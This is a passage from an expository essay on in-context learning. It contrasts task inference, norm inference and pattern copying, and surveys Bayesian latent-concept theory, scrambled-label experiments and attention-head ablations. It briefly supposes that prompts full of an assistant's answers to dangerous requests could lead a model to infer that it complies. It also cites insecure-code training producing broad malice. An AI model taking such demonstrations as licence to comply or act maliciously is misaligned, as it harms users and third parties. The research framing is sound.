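# Task inference versus norm inference in in-context learning

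## Two ways to read an example in a prompt

In-context learning is a change in a language model's answers caused by material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and its prompt is the text someone gives it when it runs. If a prompt contains three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, the model will usually continue with the French for the fourth.

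Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave in-context learning its name in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They compared three kinds of prompt, which differ in how many demonstrations they include. A demonstration is an example that pairs an input with a response. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit, which at the time meant 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. GPT-3 is long out of date, but people still build prompts this way. They deliberately chose terms that left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training.

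*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) extends the term "in-context learning" to any case where earlier text makes later text easier to predict, including following an instruction and playing a role. This broader definition is useful because a question paired with its answer shows both what sort of output goes with what sort of input and how somebody behaves, and a model could pick up on either. The difference matters most when the behaviour is bad. A model given a prompt full of an assistant's answers to dangerous requests might infer either that it should produce similar text or that the assistant complies with such requests.

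### Three travel questions and a bereavement

A harmless case shows the choice more clearly. Suppose a prompt contains three answered questions about travel. "Is Lisbon warm in March?" is answered "Mild. Bring a jacket." "How long is the train from Paris to Lyon?" is answered "Two hours." "Should I book the museum ahead?" is answered "Yes." The fourth question is from someone whose father died last week and who cannot sleep. How will the model answer?

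Task inference means reading the examples as evidence of which mapping from inputs to outputs the user wants. Here the obvious mapping is from a travel question to its shortest correct answer. That mapping doesn't cover a question about grief, so the model should answer as it would with no examples, presumably with some sentences of sympathy and advice. The examples also fit a broader mapping, "answer any question in one line". Under that mapping, the reply will be short but can still be kind, since the user has asked only for brevity.

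Norm inference means reading demonstrations as evidence of how a speaker is expected to behave in this context, including on matters the demonstrations don't cover. On this reading, the three answers look like those of a brusque speaker, so we would predict a brusque reply to the bereaved person too, something like "See a doctor." We would also predict that the reply offers no condolences and asks no questions, which has little to do with length.

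Pattern copying means repeating features of earlier text without representing either a task or a norm. For example, if the last three answers were a few words long and ended in a full stop, the next one will be short and end in a full stop too. If it sounds cold, that is a by-product. Copying might also be detectable if it carries over something that makes no sense, such as a bare "Yes" or an irrelevant mention of a jacket. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes in-context learning in general as a form of pattern completion. This is a looser idea, because completing a pattern may well require representing the rule behind it, while copying as defined here does not.

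So a curt reply to the bereaved person counts against the narrow task reading. It does little to distinguish between the broad task reading, the norm reading and plain copying, because all three allow it.

### The latent-concept account

Much of the theory of in-context learning treats the model as if it were guessing at a hidden cause of the text in front of it. The hidden cause is the latent concept, an unobserved hypothesis that the model infers from the prompt. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and c for a concept, the account is

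p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x)

p(c|x) is the weight of concept c after the model has processed the prompt, and p(y|c) is the probability of answer y to the final question if c holds (the notation omits the question). The probability of an answer is an average over concepts, weighted by p(c|x).

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out where such behaviour could come from. In their model of training data, each document has a randomly drawn concept that governs how the text moves from one word to the next. A biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a program has to work out the concept behind the document it is processing. When a prompt listed the separate facts that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ended with "Marie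 Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

Such a prompt is unlike ordinary text, since biographies hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided a condition they call distinguishability holds. The information each example gives for telling the right concept from any other must outweigh the error introduced by the unnatural joins between examples. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training data exactly and that the right concept was in those data. They also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. Examples did not help when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompt followed a concept absent from training. The account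 therefore explains how a model selects among things it already knows, but explains less about how it could learn something new.

The formula does not require c to be a task. "Be curt" can be a value of c, just as "translate into French" can. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) allows the concept to be any latent information that helps. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the same equation to personas, meaning characters with traits that hold across topics, and to a sentiment task with the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" swapped around. Because the formula is this general, a model whose answers follow it closely gives some evidence that it infers something, but no evidence that it infers a norm.

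### Two calculations

Both calculations use made-up numbers and are easiest to do with odds. The odds of the first concept against the second after seeing the examples equal the odds before seeing them, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the examples are under the first concept than under the second.

If a concept starts at odds of 1 to 99 relative to its only rival, and each example is three times as likely under the concept as under the rival, then the odds after n examples are 3ⁿ to 99.

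| Examples | Odds for the concept | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 : 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 : 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 : 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 : 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 : 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 : 99 | 88% |

The concept overtakes its rival at the fifth example. Each example does the same amount of work, yet the first two hardly show in the probability and the fourth and fifth move it by about a quarter each. A model can therefore look unmoved by a handful of examples and then change quickly, with no change in how it treats them. (In real models each further example seems to count for somewhat less than the one before, and the law that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona examples allows for this.)

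The second calculation keeps the factor of three but replaces the single concept with two, "be curt about travel" and "be curt about everything". Under either concept, a curt answer to a travel question is 90% likely, compared with 30% under the assistant's ordinary manner. The prior probabilities are 4% for curt about travel, 1% for curt about everything and 95% for the ordinary manner. Ten curt travel answers nearly eliminate the ordinary manner. The odds between the two curt concepts stay at 4 to 1 however many such answers are added, because each answer is equally likely under both, making the likelihood ratio one.

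Those odds determine how likely the model is to answer the bereaved person curtly. Suppose that a speaker who is curt about everything answers the grief question curtly 90% of the time, and that the other two concepts make such an answer 5% likely. After ten travel examples, the chance of a curt reply is about 22%. If the two small priors are swapped, so that curt about everything starts at 4% and curt about travel at 1%, the chance after the same ten examples is 73%. Travel examples cannot distinguish these two kinds of speaker, so the prediction depends on the prior. The prior comes from the text the model first learned from and then from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

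In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a reason to expect that prior to assign the broad concept substantial probability. They propose asking what sort of character would give a particular response in a given situation, and they observe that certain kinds of conduct tend to occur together in human writing. For example, people who are curt with strangers about trains are probably curt with them about other things too. Their argument is mainly about training, which changes the model's weights, so applying it to examples in a prompt requires a further step.

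The second calculation also rests on an unstated assumption that the questions are given. In the model of Xie and colleagues, the concept generates the entire text, including the questions, so the choice of questions is also evidence. If "curt about travel" produces only travel questions and "curt about everything" produces them one time in ten, each travel question multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow concept by ten, and three multiply them by a thousand. People reason about samples this way. When shown the numbers 2, 16 and 4, they tend to guess that the rule is "powers of two" rather than "even numbers", because there are only 7 powers of two up to 100 but 50 even numbers, and drawing three powers of two from the even numbers would be a suspicious coincidence.

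Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested five models for the same habit, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. They told each model what numbers a program had produced and asked whether it would also produce some other number. They found no strong preference for the narrower rule. An effect appeared when the prompt spelled out each number's properties, and GPT-4o then came close to human judgements. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current ones. Taking the questions as given seems fair for norms, because in a conversation the user picks the topic and the speaker under observation only answers. It is less safe for tasks, because whoever writes the demonstrations picks the inputs to fit the task.

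*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, by Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, tested this kind of ambiguity with sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. The labels depended on only one of the two features. With one example of each label, either feature could explain the difference. Further examples identify the right one only if they separate the features, with some animals indoors and some people outdoors. Given up to twenty such examples, the best model of that period, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, beat human participants but fell well short of an ideal Bayesian learner. In the travel prompt, no example separates curtness from the topic, since every curt answer is about travel.

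### Four tests

A test has to alter something on which the readings disagree. The formula points to four such changes.

An experimenter can distinguish the two readings by asking about an unrelated topic, such as grief, because concepts that agree on every travel question can differ only on other topics. The narrow task reading predicts that the travel examples will have no effect there, and the norm reading predicts that the curtness will carry over. Some models are curt anyway, so the comparison needs a control, the same grief question with no examples before it. Asking about grief shows how the model already weights the two concepts, whereas adding a non-travel example to the prompt changes those weights. With the numbers above, one curt answer about cooking triples the odds of the broad concept against the narrow one, and one friendly answer about cooking cuts them to a seventh.

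The second change alters the content of the examples but keeps their layout. Experimenters can replace the curt answers with equally short but friendly ones, such as "Mild, and lovely for walking!" If the model was only copying length, it should give the same short reply about grief as before. If it had inferred a brusque speaker, the tone of the reply should now improve. Experimenters can also make the answers wrong, or assign the labels at random, and see whether the model's output changes. If it doesn't, that would suggest the model was using the examples for their format, or for the general kind of question they contain.

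The experimenter can also keep every word of the examples and change whether the prompt presents them as conduct or as information. A continuation framing presents the text as behaviour to carry on. An information framing might present the same three exchanges as a log from a travel website that the user wants checked for errors. Someone else's log is about equally likely to appear whether the present speaker is brusque or kind, so its likelihood ratio is near one and norm inference predicts that the effect fades. Copying predicts that the effect persists, because the words are still there. Task inference is harder to test this way, because a log to be checked also gives little evidence about which task is wanted. An instruction to reuse only the log's format helps, because it restores the evidence about the task and leaves the evidence about conduct weak.

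Marks and colleagues describe a parallel from training. A model trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for can become broadly malicious, but a model trained to write the same code in response to explicit requests does not. In their account, writing insecure code on request is evidence of obedience but not of malice. Researchers have since also varied the framing of bad examples in prompts, which don't change the model's weights.

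The last test is to change who produced the examples, such as by attributing the curt answers to a rival firm's assistant or to the user's brother. On the task reading, this should make little difference, because the mapping from travel questions to short answers is the same whoever demonstrates it. If the model has inferred the character of one particular speaker, answers by another should stop affecting its output. If it has inferred a group's norm, answers by other members should still matter because they are evidence of that norm, and answers by several members should count for more than answers by one.

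Two sets of results suggest that asking a model what it has inferred is an unreliable way to find out. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, found that models could sometimes learn from examples without being able to explain the rule they were using, and could sometimes produce a useful description of a task yet fail to learn from one written by a human. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, ruled out ambiguous examples as an explanation by giving four models 100 or 200 labelled examples that fitted only one rule. The models often labelled new cases accurately but still stated the wrong rule, typically by adding irrelevant attributes. In the account, then, "inferring a concept" describes how a model's answers depend on the prompt, and the model may not be able to put the concept into words.

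Both readings can be true at once, so the tests will not always favor one over the other. Because the sum over concepts is a mixture, a model can give weight to both a task and a norm. For example, copying may determine the length of an answer while an inferred norm determines its tone. One hypothesis may also contain another. A person who is curt about everything is also curt about travel, and a persona includes habits in how it carries out tasks. Evidence that a model has identified a task therefore does not rule out that it has also inferred a norm. Often the most informative measurement is how far an effect spreads and which changes of framing and speaker it survives.

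### Inside the network

Copying an example, inferring a task from it and inferring a norm from it might rely on different mechanisms inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers attached to each token, called its activations. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space can correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a mood.

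An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights had 40 layers with 40 heads in each. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared a page ago and the text has just reached "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway". Induction heads are the obvious candidate for pattern copying, although they may have other uses.

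A function vector is a vector taken from a model's attention-head outputs on prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding it to the model's activations makes the model perform that task without the demonstrations. For example, if the vector comes from prompts that pair words with their opposites, adding it while the model processes "hot" on its own makes "cold" the likely continuation. The vector seems to capture the result of task inference in a form that can be reused in other prompts.

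Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, study a closely related vector, the average activation for one task minus the average over all tasks. They also apply it to personas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three characters and expressed its activations as a blend of three persona vectors. The share of the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95. The activations moved as the account would predict, but the measurement is observational, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on them.

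To find that out, researchers ablate components of the model, which means disabling them, usually by replacing each component's output with its average. If ablating a few heads makes the model fail the opposites task but leaves its other abilities intact, the task depended on those heads. Yan and colleagues did something similar with directions in small transformers that they had trained on rolls of biased dice. Suppressing the directions for familiar dice removed all the benefit of context for those dice, but only about 12% of the benefit for unfamiliar ones. Suppressing a separate set of directions removed 96% of the benefit for unfamiliar dice and 4% for familiar ones. So one small network can contain two largely separate ways of using its context, one for tasks it knows and one for tasks it does not.

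Steering works in the opposite direction, by adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common method is to average the activations over texts that show a trait, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior odds of a concept, whereas examples supply the likelihood ratio. In the first calculation, a steering vector that raised the prior odds ninefold, from 1:99 to 1:11, would let the concept overtake its rival at the third example instead of the fifth.

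## Scrambled labels: recognising a known task and learning a new one

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment that changes the content of the examples but keeps their layout. The experiment replaced every label in ordinary classification prompts, such as film reviews each followed by "positive" or "negative", with one drawn at random from the same set. On a two-way task, this made about half the labels wrong. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models, whereas a model that worked out the task from the pairing of reviews with labels should have dropped to guessing.

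The experiment covered 26 datasets and six language models, including GPT-3, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. It normally used 16 demonstrations. Scores fell by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J (6 billion weights) lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

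The researchers then damaged other parts of the prompt to find out what the models were using. When they replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Listing the inputs without labels, or the labels without inputs, was about as bad as giving no demonstrations, or worse. So the models of that time gained a lot from seeing what kind of text was coming and which answers were possible, provided the prompt kept the layout of a text followed by an answer.

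This result is surprising on the latent-concept account. Suppose one concept, "labels the sentiment correctly", gives the right label 95% of the time, and a rival, "labels at random", gives it 50% of the time. If 8 of 16 labels are wrong, the likelihood ratio favours the random labeller by about 590,000 to 1. Even if the random labeller started out a thousand times less probable, it would become almost 600 times more probable, and accuracy would drop to chance. The models' accuracy did not drop to chance. Either they gave each pairing far less weight than an ideal Bayesian would, or their training had left them with practically no concept of a random labeller. The account can still be right if most of the evidence comes from the inputs and the label words taken separately, which is roughly how Min and colleagues interpreted their result.

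The averages hide some exceptions, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. The tasks were also established benchmarks, such as judging sentiment or spotting paraphrases, which a model could know from its training text. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means capturing how inputs correspond to labels. They accepted that the models learned in a looser sense, by adapting to the format and the possible answers.

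### Correct, random and abstract labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that ordinary prompts mix together. Task recognition means identifying from the demonstrations a task the model already knows, without using the pairing of inputs with labels. Task learning means picking up from the demonstrations a pairing that the model did not already have. If a model only recognises tasks, then

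p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

Here x is the new input and y is its label. The right-hand side includes the inputs and the labels but not their pairing, so shuffling the labels among the inputs would not change its value.

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. The first had correct labels in ordinary words, so both recognition and learning could help. The second had random labels, as in the 2022 experiment, so only recognition could help. The third had abstract labels, such as 0 and 1, and no wording that revealed the task. Even abstract labels can carry a hint, and the models tended to associate 0 with "negative". The researchers therefore randomly reassigned the numbers to the classes for every prompt, so a model could score above chance only by using the pairing in that prompt.

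They ran all three on 16 classification datasets with models from three families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and Meta's LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, more examples barely helped small models but steadily improved large ones. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. The improvement was steeper for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

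Most of the 2022 experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples, and in these the gap between correct and random labels was small. Pan and colleagues found that the gap widened as models and prompts grew, because larger models benefited from the correct pairings and lost that benefit when the labels were random. Insensitivity to wrong labels was therefore partly a limitation of small models and should not be expected of current ones.

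They also raised a difficulty with separating recognition from learning. A model that maps good reviews to 1 and bad ones to 0 might be connecting the numbers to categories it already knew. In that case, what they measured as learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

### Selecting a skill, then adjusting it

In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) derived both abilities, which they call retrieving a skill and acquiring one, from one Bayesian calculation. In their model, a task is a linear function, and the tasks in the training data come in clusters. Each cluster m has a central slope wₘ and a prior weight πₘ. The examples in a prompt change the weights of the clusters, as in the earlier table of odds, and move the centre of each cluster towards the function that the examples follow.

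The second effect has a simple form when there is a single input variable, the squares of the inputs average one and the examples contain no noise. After k examples, the centre is at

w̃ₘ = (wₘ + kδw*) / (1 + kδ)

where w* is the slope in the examples. The quantity δ is the variance of slopes within a cluster divided by the variance of the noise that the model expects in the labels. It is small when training has made the model confident that tasks lie close to the familiar centres. If δ is 0.01, ten examples move the centre 9% of the way to the new slope, a hundred move it half the way and a thousand move it 91%. The weights change much faster, because each example multiplies the odds. So a few examples are enough to select a known skill, and it takes many more to change that skill into a new one.

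The calculation predicts that a few examples can worsen performance if they lead the model to the wrong skill. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 a question in English about the colour of an apple, followed by its Korean translation, and then a question in English about the colour of a banana. The model should have translated the second question, but instead it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow.

The other prediction concerns random labels. They should help at first, by pointing to the right skill, and then hurt once there are enough of them for the model to start fitting the noise. Min and colleagues had varied the number of examples only up to 32. When Lin and Lee went further, using models with room for longer prompts, errors did begin to rise, and they did so much earlier than with correct labels. They found a similar turn in GPT-4 with a task that used the plus sign for a biased version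 of addition:

| Examples | Answers correct for ordinary addition | Answers correct for biased addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

With one or two examples, GPT-4 mostly did ordinary addition, even though every example contradicted it. By eight examples, it mostly followed the new rule. The results in the table match the shape of the formula's curve, though the formula is at best a guide to that shape because real language tasks are not linear functions. A test with only a few examples could therefore miss an effect that appears with more.

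Even if one calculation can produce both abilities, a network may still use different parts for each. The small transformers that Yan and colleagues trained on dice had largely separate directions for familiar and unfamiliar dice. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that the two abilities separate, or even compete, during training. They used the random and abstract settings to test saved intermediate versions of models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights. They counted competition whenever one score rose and the other fell between two versions, each by more than one percentage point. This happened in every model, and in some more than half the time. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning (correlation −0.59).

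I think the frequency is weak evidence, since two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The correlation comes from a small set of models, two of which don't fit the trend. A more practical result is that the version best at recognition was usually not the one best at learning. Wang and colleagues combined the answers of two such versions, and the two small models together outperformed a single model more than twice their combined size.

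### Two scores for an attention head

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, tried to locate each ability in particular attention heads. A transformer scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's output vector, called its unembedding, with the activations at the last position in the prompt. Each head adds its output to those activations, so their method can measure which tokens' scores it raises.

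Write a for a head's output at the last position and u(y) for the unembedding of label y. The label vectors together span a small subspace, and P is the projection onto it. The recognition score is the length of the part of the output that lies in this subspace:

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

The learning score measures how far that part favours the correct label y* over the wrong labels y′:

learning score = average over y′ of a · (u(y*) − u(y′)), divided by ‖Pa‖

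Suppose there are two labels, "positive" and "negative", whose vectors are perpendicular and of length one, and "positive" is correct. A head that adds 3 along each vector has a high recognition score, 4.2, but a learning score of zero, because it raises both labels equally. A head that adds 0.3 along "positive" and subtracts 0.3 along "negative" has a recognition score of only 0.4 but a learning score of 1.4, the highest possible in this example. The first head makes it likely that the answer will be one of the two labels, and the second affects which one.

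Yang and colleagues computed these scores in six Llama 3, Qwen2 and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion weights. They used seven datasets on sentiment, subjectivity, question types and inference between sentences, with eight demonstrations per prompt. They then ablated the top 3% of heads by each score, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama3-8B. They measured accuracy and how often the model answered with one of the labels in the prompt, correct or not.

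Removing the recognition heads cut the proportion of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed. Removing the learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but that proportion by only about 10%, so the model was still giving labels but choosing among them badly. When the letters of the example texts were scrambled, leaving nothing to learn from how texts and labels were paired, removing the learning heads had almost no effect, while removing the recognition heads still did great damage. When the labels were replaced with numbers, the recognition heads mattered much less and the learning heads mattered as much as with the original labels.

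Steering gave a matching result, with some exceptions. Yang and colleagues built a vector from each set of heads, in the same way as a function vector, and added it on prompts without demonstrations. Vectors from the recognition heads brought classification accuracy up to about the level that demonstrations give, and vectors from the learning heads did less. In the two Qwen models the two kinds of vector worked about equally well. These models were already better than the others without demonstrations, so there may have been less for recognition to add. On a different task, writing a film review with a requested sentiment, the learning heads gave the better vectors. That makes sense, because an open-ended review has no short list of permitted answers to recognise. (In Yi-34B, though, steering made the reviews worse than leaving the model alone.)

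I think the names of the scores need some care, because "recognition" means different things in different papers. Pan and colleagues include applying what the model already knows about the task, which is how a model can beat guessing when the labels are random. Yang and colleagues include only identifying the set of labels, and count anything that favours the right label as learning. A learning head that makes "positive" more likely after a good review could therefore be using a pairing from the prompt or the ordinary meaning of the word. The learning heads put much of their attention on the new input and less on the demonstrated labels, which fits the second possibility. But they still mattered when the labels were numbers, where the correct pairing had to come from the prompt, so they probably do some of both.

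This also explains the odd finding that the learning heads sit in earlier layers than the recognition heads. The scores concern output tokens. The correct label overtakes the wrong labels after a few layers, but the labels as a group overtake the rest of the vocabulary only much later. The order of the heads therefore doesn't imply that the model learns the task before recognising it.

To test whether recognition heads are simply induction heads, Yang and colleagues ranked all heads by their recognition and learning scores and checked where the top 10% of induction heads fell. On average, these ranked near the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. Randomly picked heads would also average around 50%, so a strong induction head was no more likely than any other to be a learning head. Some of the overlap with recognition follows from the definitions. Yang and colleagues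 identified induction heads by how strongly they attend from the end of the prompt to the demonstrated labels, and a head that copies from those positions will tend to produce output in the space the labels span. Ablating the induction heads also had much the same effect as ablating the recognition heads.

The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied. In the Llama models, ablating the recognition heads found on film reviews brought accuracy close to zero on three other datasets, two of which tested inference between sentences. A shared set of heads thus seems to help determine what kind of answer the prompt requires, whatever the task.

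### How a nonsense label gets its meaning

Arbitrary labels are the clearest case of task learning, because the model can't know in advance that "foo" stands for a pleasant evening. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights handle such labels. The prompts had up to twelve sentences, each followed by an invented word such as "foo" or "bar".

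About twenty heads in the middle layers carry the class of each labelled sentence in the prompt, such as complaint or compliment, to the position of its label. That position then holds the label's identity and the sentence's class. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored classes and copy the labels stored with the matching ones. Gao and Gao call these reader heads and describe them as, in effect, induction heads that match on a class. Unlike ordinary induction heads, they can match two complaints that have no words in common.

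To check this, they swapped parts of the activations between prompts that differed in only one respect. Replacing a compliment with a complaint changed the answer through the stored class, while replacing it with a different compliment of the same length changed almost nothing. So the answer depended on the kind of sentence before each label and hardly at all on its wording. This is hard to reconcile with simple pattern copying, since the model has to represent a class to find the right label to copy.

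Heads in the early layers of the circuit detect whether any label has occurred more than once, and they help to switch on the reader heads. Without a repeated label, the reader heads attend to the very start of the prompt and favour no particular label. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. A repeated label is a sign that the text is a list of labelled items, so the switch acts as a crude check on the kind of text. The model also has about two dozen heads that suppress the most recent label. Disabling them nearly triples the model's preference for the correct label, but also biases the model towards the most recent one.

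Gao and Gao found the same types of component in models from one family, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. This revises the 2023 conclusion that only large models can learn a new pairing. Small models still seem to have trouble when a label's existing meaning conflicts with its use, such as "positive" for bad reviews. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models cannot make such label flips.

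The circuit also helps address the worry that what looks like learning is really recognition. The model never learned to attach labels to some distinctions, such as the parity of a word or its third letter, however many demonstrations it had. It did not represent these distinctions in a usable form at the point where it had to answer. When Gao and Gao wrote the class into the label positions by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. So the model learned from the prompt which label went with which class, but it needed to have the classes already. When the labels were ordinary words for the classes, the same types of head carried the part of the answer that followed the demonstrations, while the part that followed the meaning of the words came from outside the circuit. At least here, using the prompt's pairing and using the known meaning of a label are partly separate processes.

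### Predicting without the rule

Learning can be incomplete when the concepts are more complicated. In the study by Liu and colleagues, each item had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule used at most four of them. A rule might require several attributes to have certain levels, or any one of several, or at least some minimum number of them. The models labelled new items correctly 67 to 83% of the time, but the rules they stated gave the correct label only 50 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

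Breaking the rules into components showed where the models went wrong. No model named exactly the right set of attributes. On average they listed between 6.6 and 7.5, nearly all of those available. Telling the models which attributes mattered helped most of them a lot when the rule required all its conditions to hold, but didn't help with the other two kinds of rule. Given both the attributes and their levels, a model could usually state the whole rule, although for rules requiring a minimum number of conditions it sometimes needed that number too. Even then, adding one unnecessary level to each condition made recovery worse in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type.

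Training a model to state rules can also make its direct predictions worse. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to state rules, it recovered 96% of them, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to chance. Training on both tasks together gave 97% recovery and 98% accuracy. The fall to chance may just mean that the model had got used to producing only rules. A similar gap between what a model states and what it does probably exists for norms. If a model behaves as though it had inferred "this speaker is curt", its description of the speaker may still be wrong or include traits that don't affect its behaviour.

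### When a model fails to recognise the task

The experiments so far do not fully rule out copying. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, measured recognition by reading the model's activations at the position of a label. In a prompt that pairs countries with their capitals, the word "capital" becomes the top candidate at an intermediate layer although it appears nowhere in the prompt, but this does not happen when "foo" and "bar" replace the cities. Using this measure on eight models with up to 40 billion weights, they found that models did not always recognise a task even when all the labels were correct.

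When the model didn't recognise the task, it copied the label of an example similar to the new input, whether or not that label was right. If the prompt contained no similar example, the model tended to repeat the first example's label. When the model did recognise the task and no example was similar, replacing the labels at random made little difference, as in the 2022 experiment. Copying therefore seems to be a fallback these models used when they didn't recognise the task, and the effect of a wrong label depended on how similar its example was to the new input.

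*In-Context Fixation* (2026) makes a stronger case that the demonstrated labels influence the answer, with experiments on six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. When every demonstration had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and almost none on the sensible answer. The paper treats this as retrieval from the set of demonstrated labels, and argues that a Bayesian learner should have ignored the varied nonsense labels as uninformative.

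I don't think that last step is right. Varied nonsense labels are good evidence of what answers look like in this text, even though they reveal little about which label goes with which input. If every answer so far has come from a list of five odd words, the next one probably will too, so a Bayesian predicting the text would put much of its probability on that list. The result is compatible with copying, but we would also expect it from a model that had inferred the form of the answers and had no way to choose among them.

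### Scrambled labels as conduct

When a model recognises a task from its label set and format, it is inferring what kind of text it is reading. Given some reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", it infers something like "this is a sentiment exercise" and answers the way such exercises usually go. Models therefore sometimes do more than learn the mapping in the demonstrations. Norm inference would need a similar step, from a series of answers to a kind of speaker. But in these experiments the hidden cause is always a task, and the evidence that a model has inferred it comes from answers to more questions of the demonstrated kind.

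A model could also treat scrambled labels as evidence about the speaker. Someone who calls half the good films bad is presumably careless, or isn't trying. A model that inferred carelessness should label the next review carelessly too, and its accuracy should fall towards chance. In the 2022 experiments, accuracy barely fell, which counts against this reading for those models and numbers of examples. The later rise in errors that Lin and Lee found with longer prompts fits this reading better, but it fits task learning just as well, because a model learning a random mapping also gets worse at the real one.

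An unrelated question would help to separate the two. For example, one could ask the model to add up a column of figures after a hundred reviews with scrambled labels, and compare its accuracy with that after a hundred correctly labelled reviews. If the model has only learned a noisy mapping from reviews to labels, it should do the arithmetic equally well in both cases, but if it has inferred a careless speaker, it should make more mistakes after the scrambled labels. None of these studies ran that comparison.

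## Switching off induction heads and function-vector heads

A correct answer to a few-shot prompt often doesn't show whether the model copied it or worked out the task. Ablation, which disables chosen attention heads, tests this more directly. If the model answers by copying, its accuracy should collapse without the induction heads. If it relies on an internal representation of the task, its accuracy should depend more on the heads whose outputs make up function vectors. The original evidence for each kind of head came from separate studies that measured in-context learning differently, which turned out to matter a great deal.

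### How an induction head copies

An induction head depends on an earlier-layer head that copies information about each token into the next position. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley", the position of "Dursley" then holds the information that the previous token was "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head uses that information to attend to "Dursley". The mechanism therefore needs at least two layers.

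Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They identified these heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help. To qualify, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make that token more likely as the next output.

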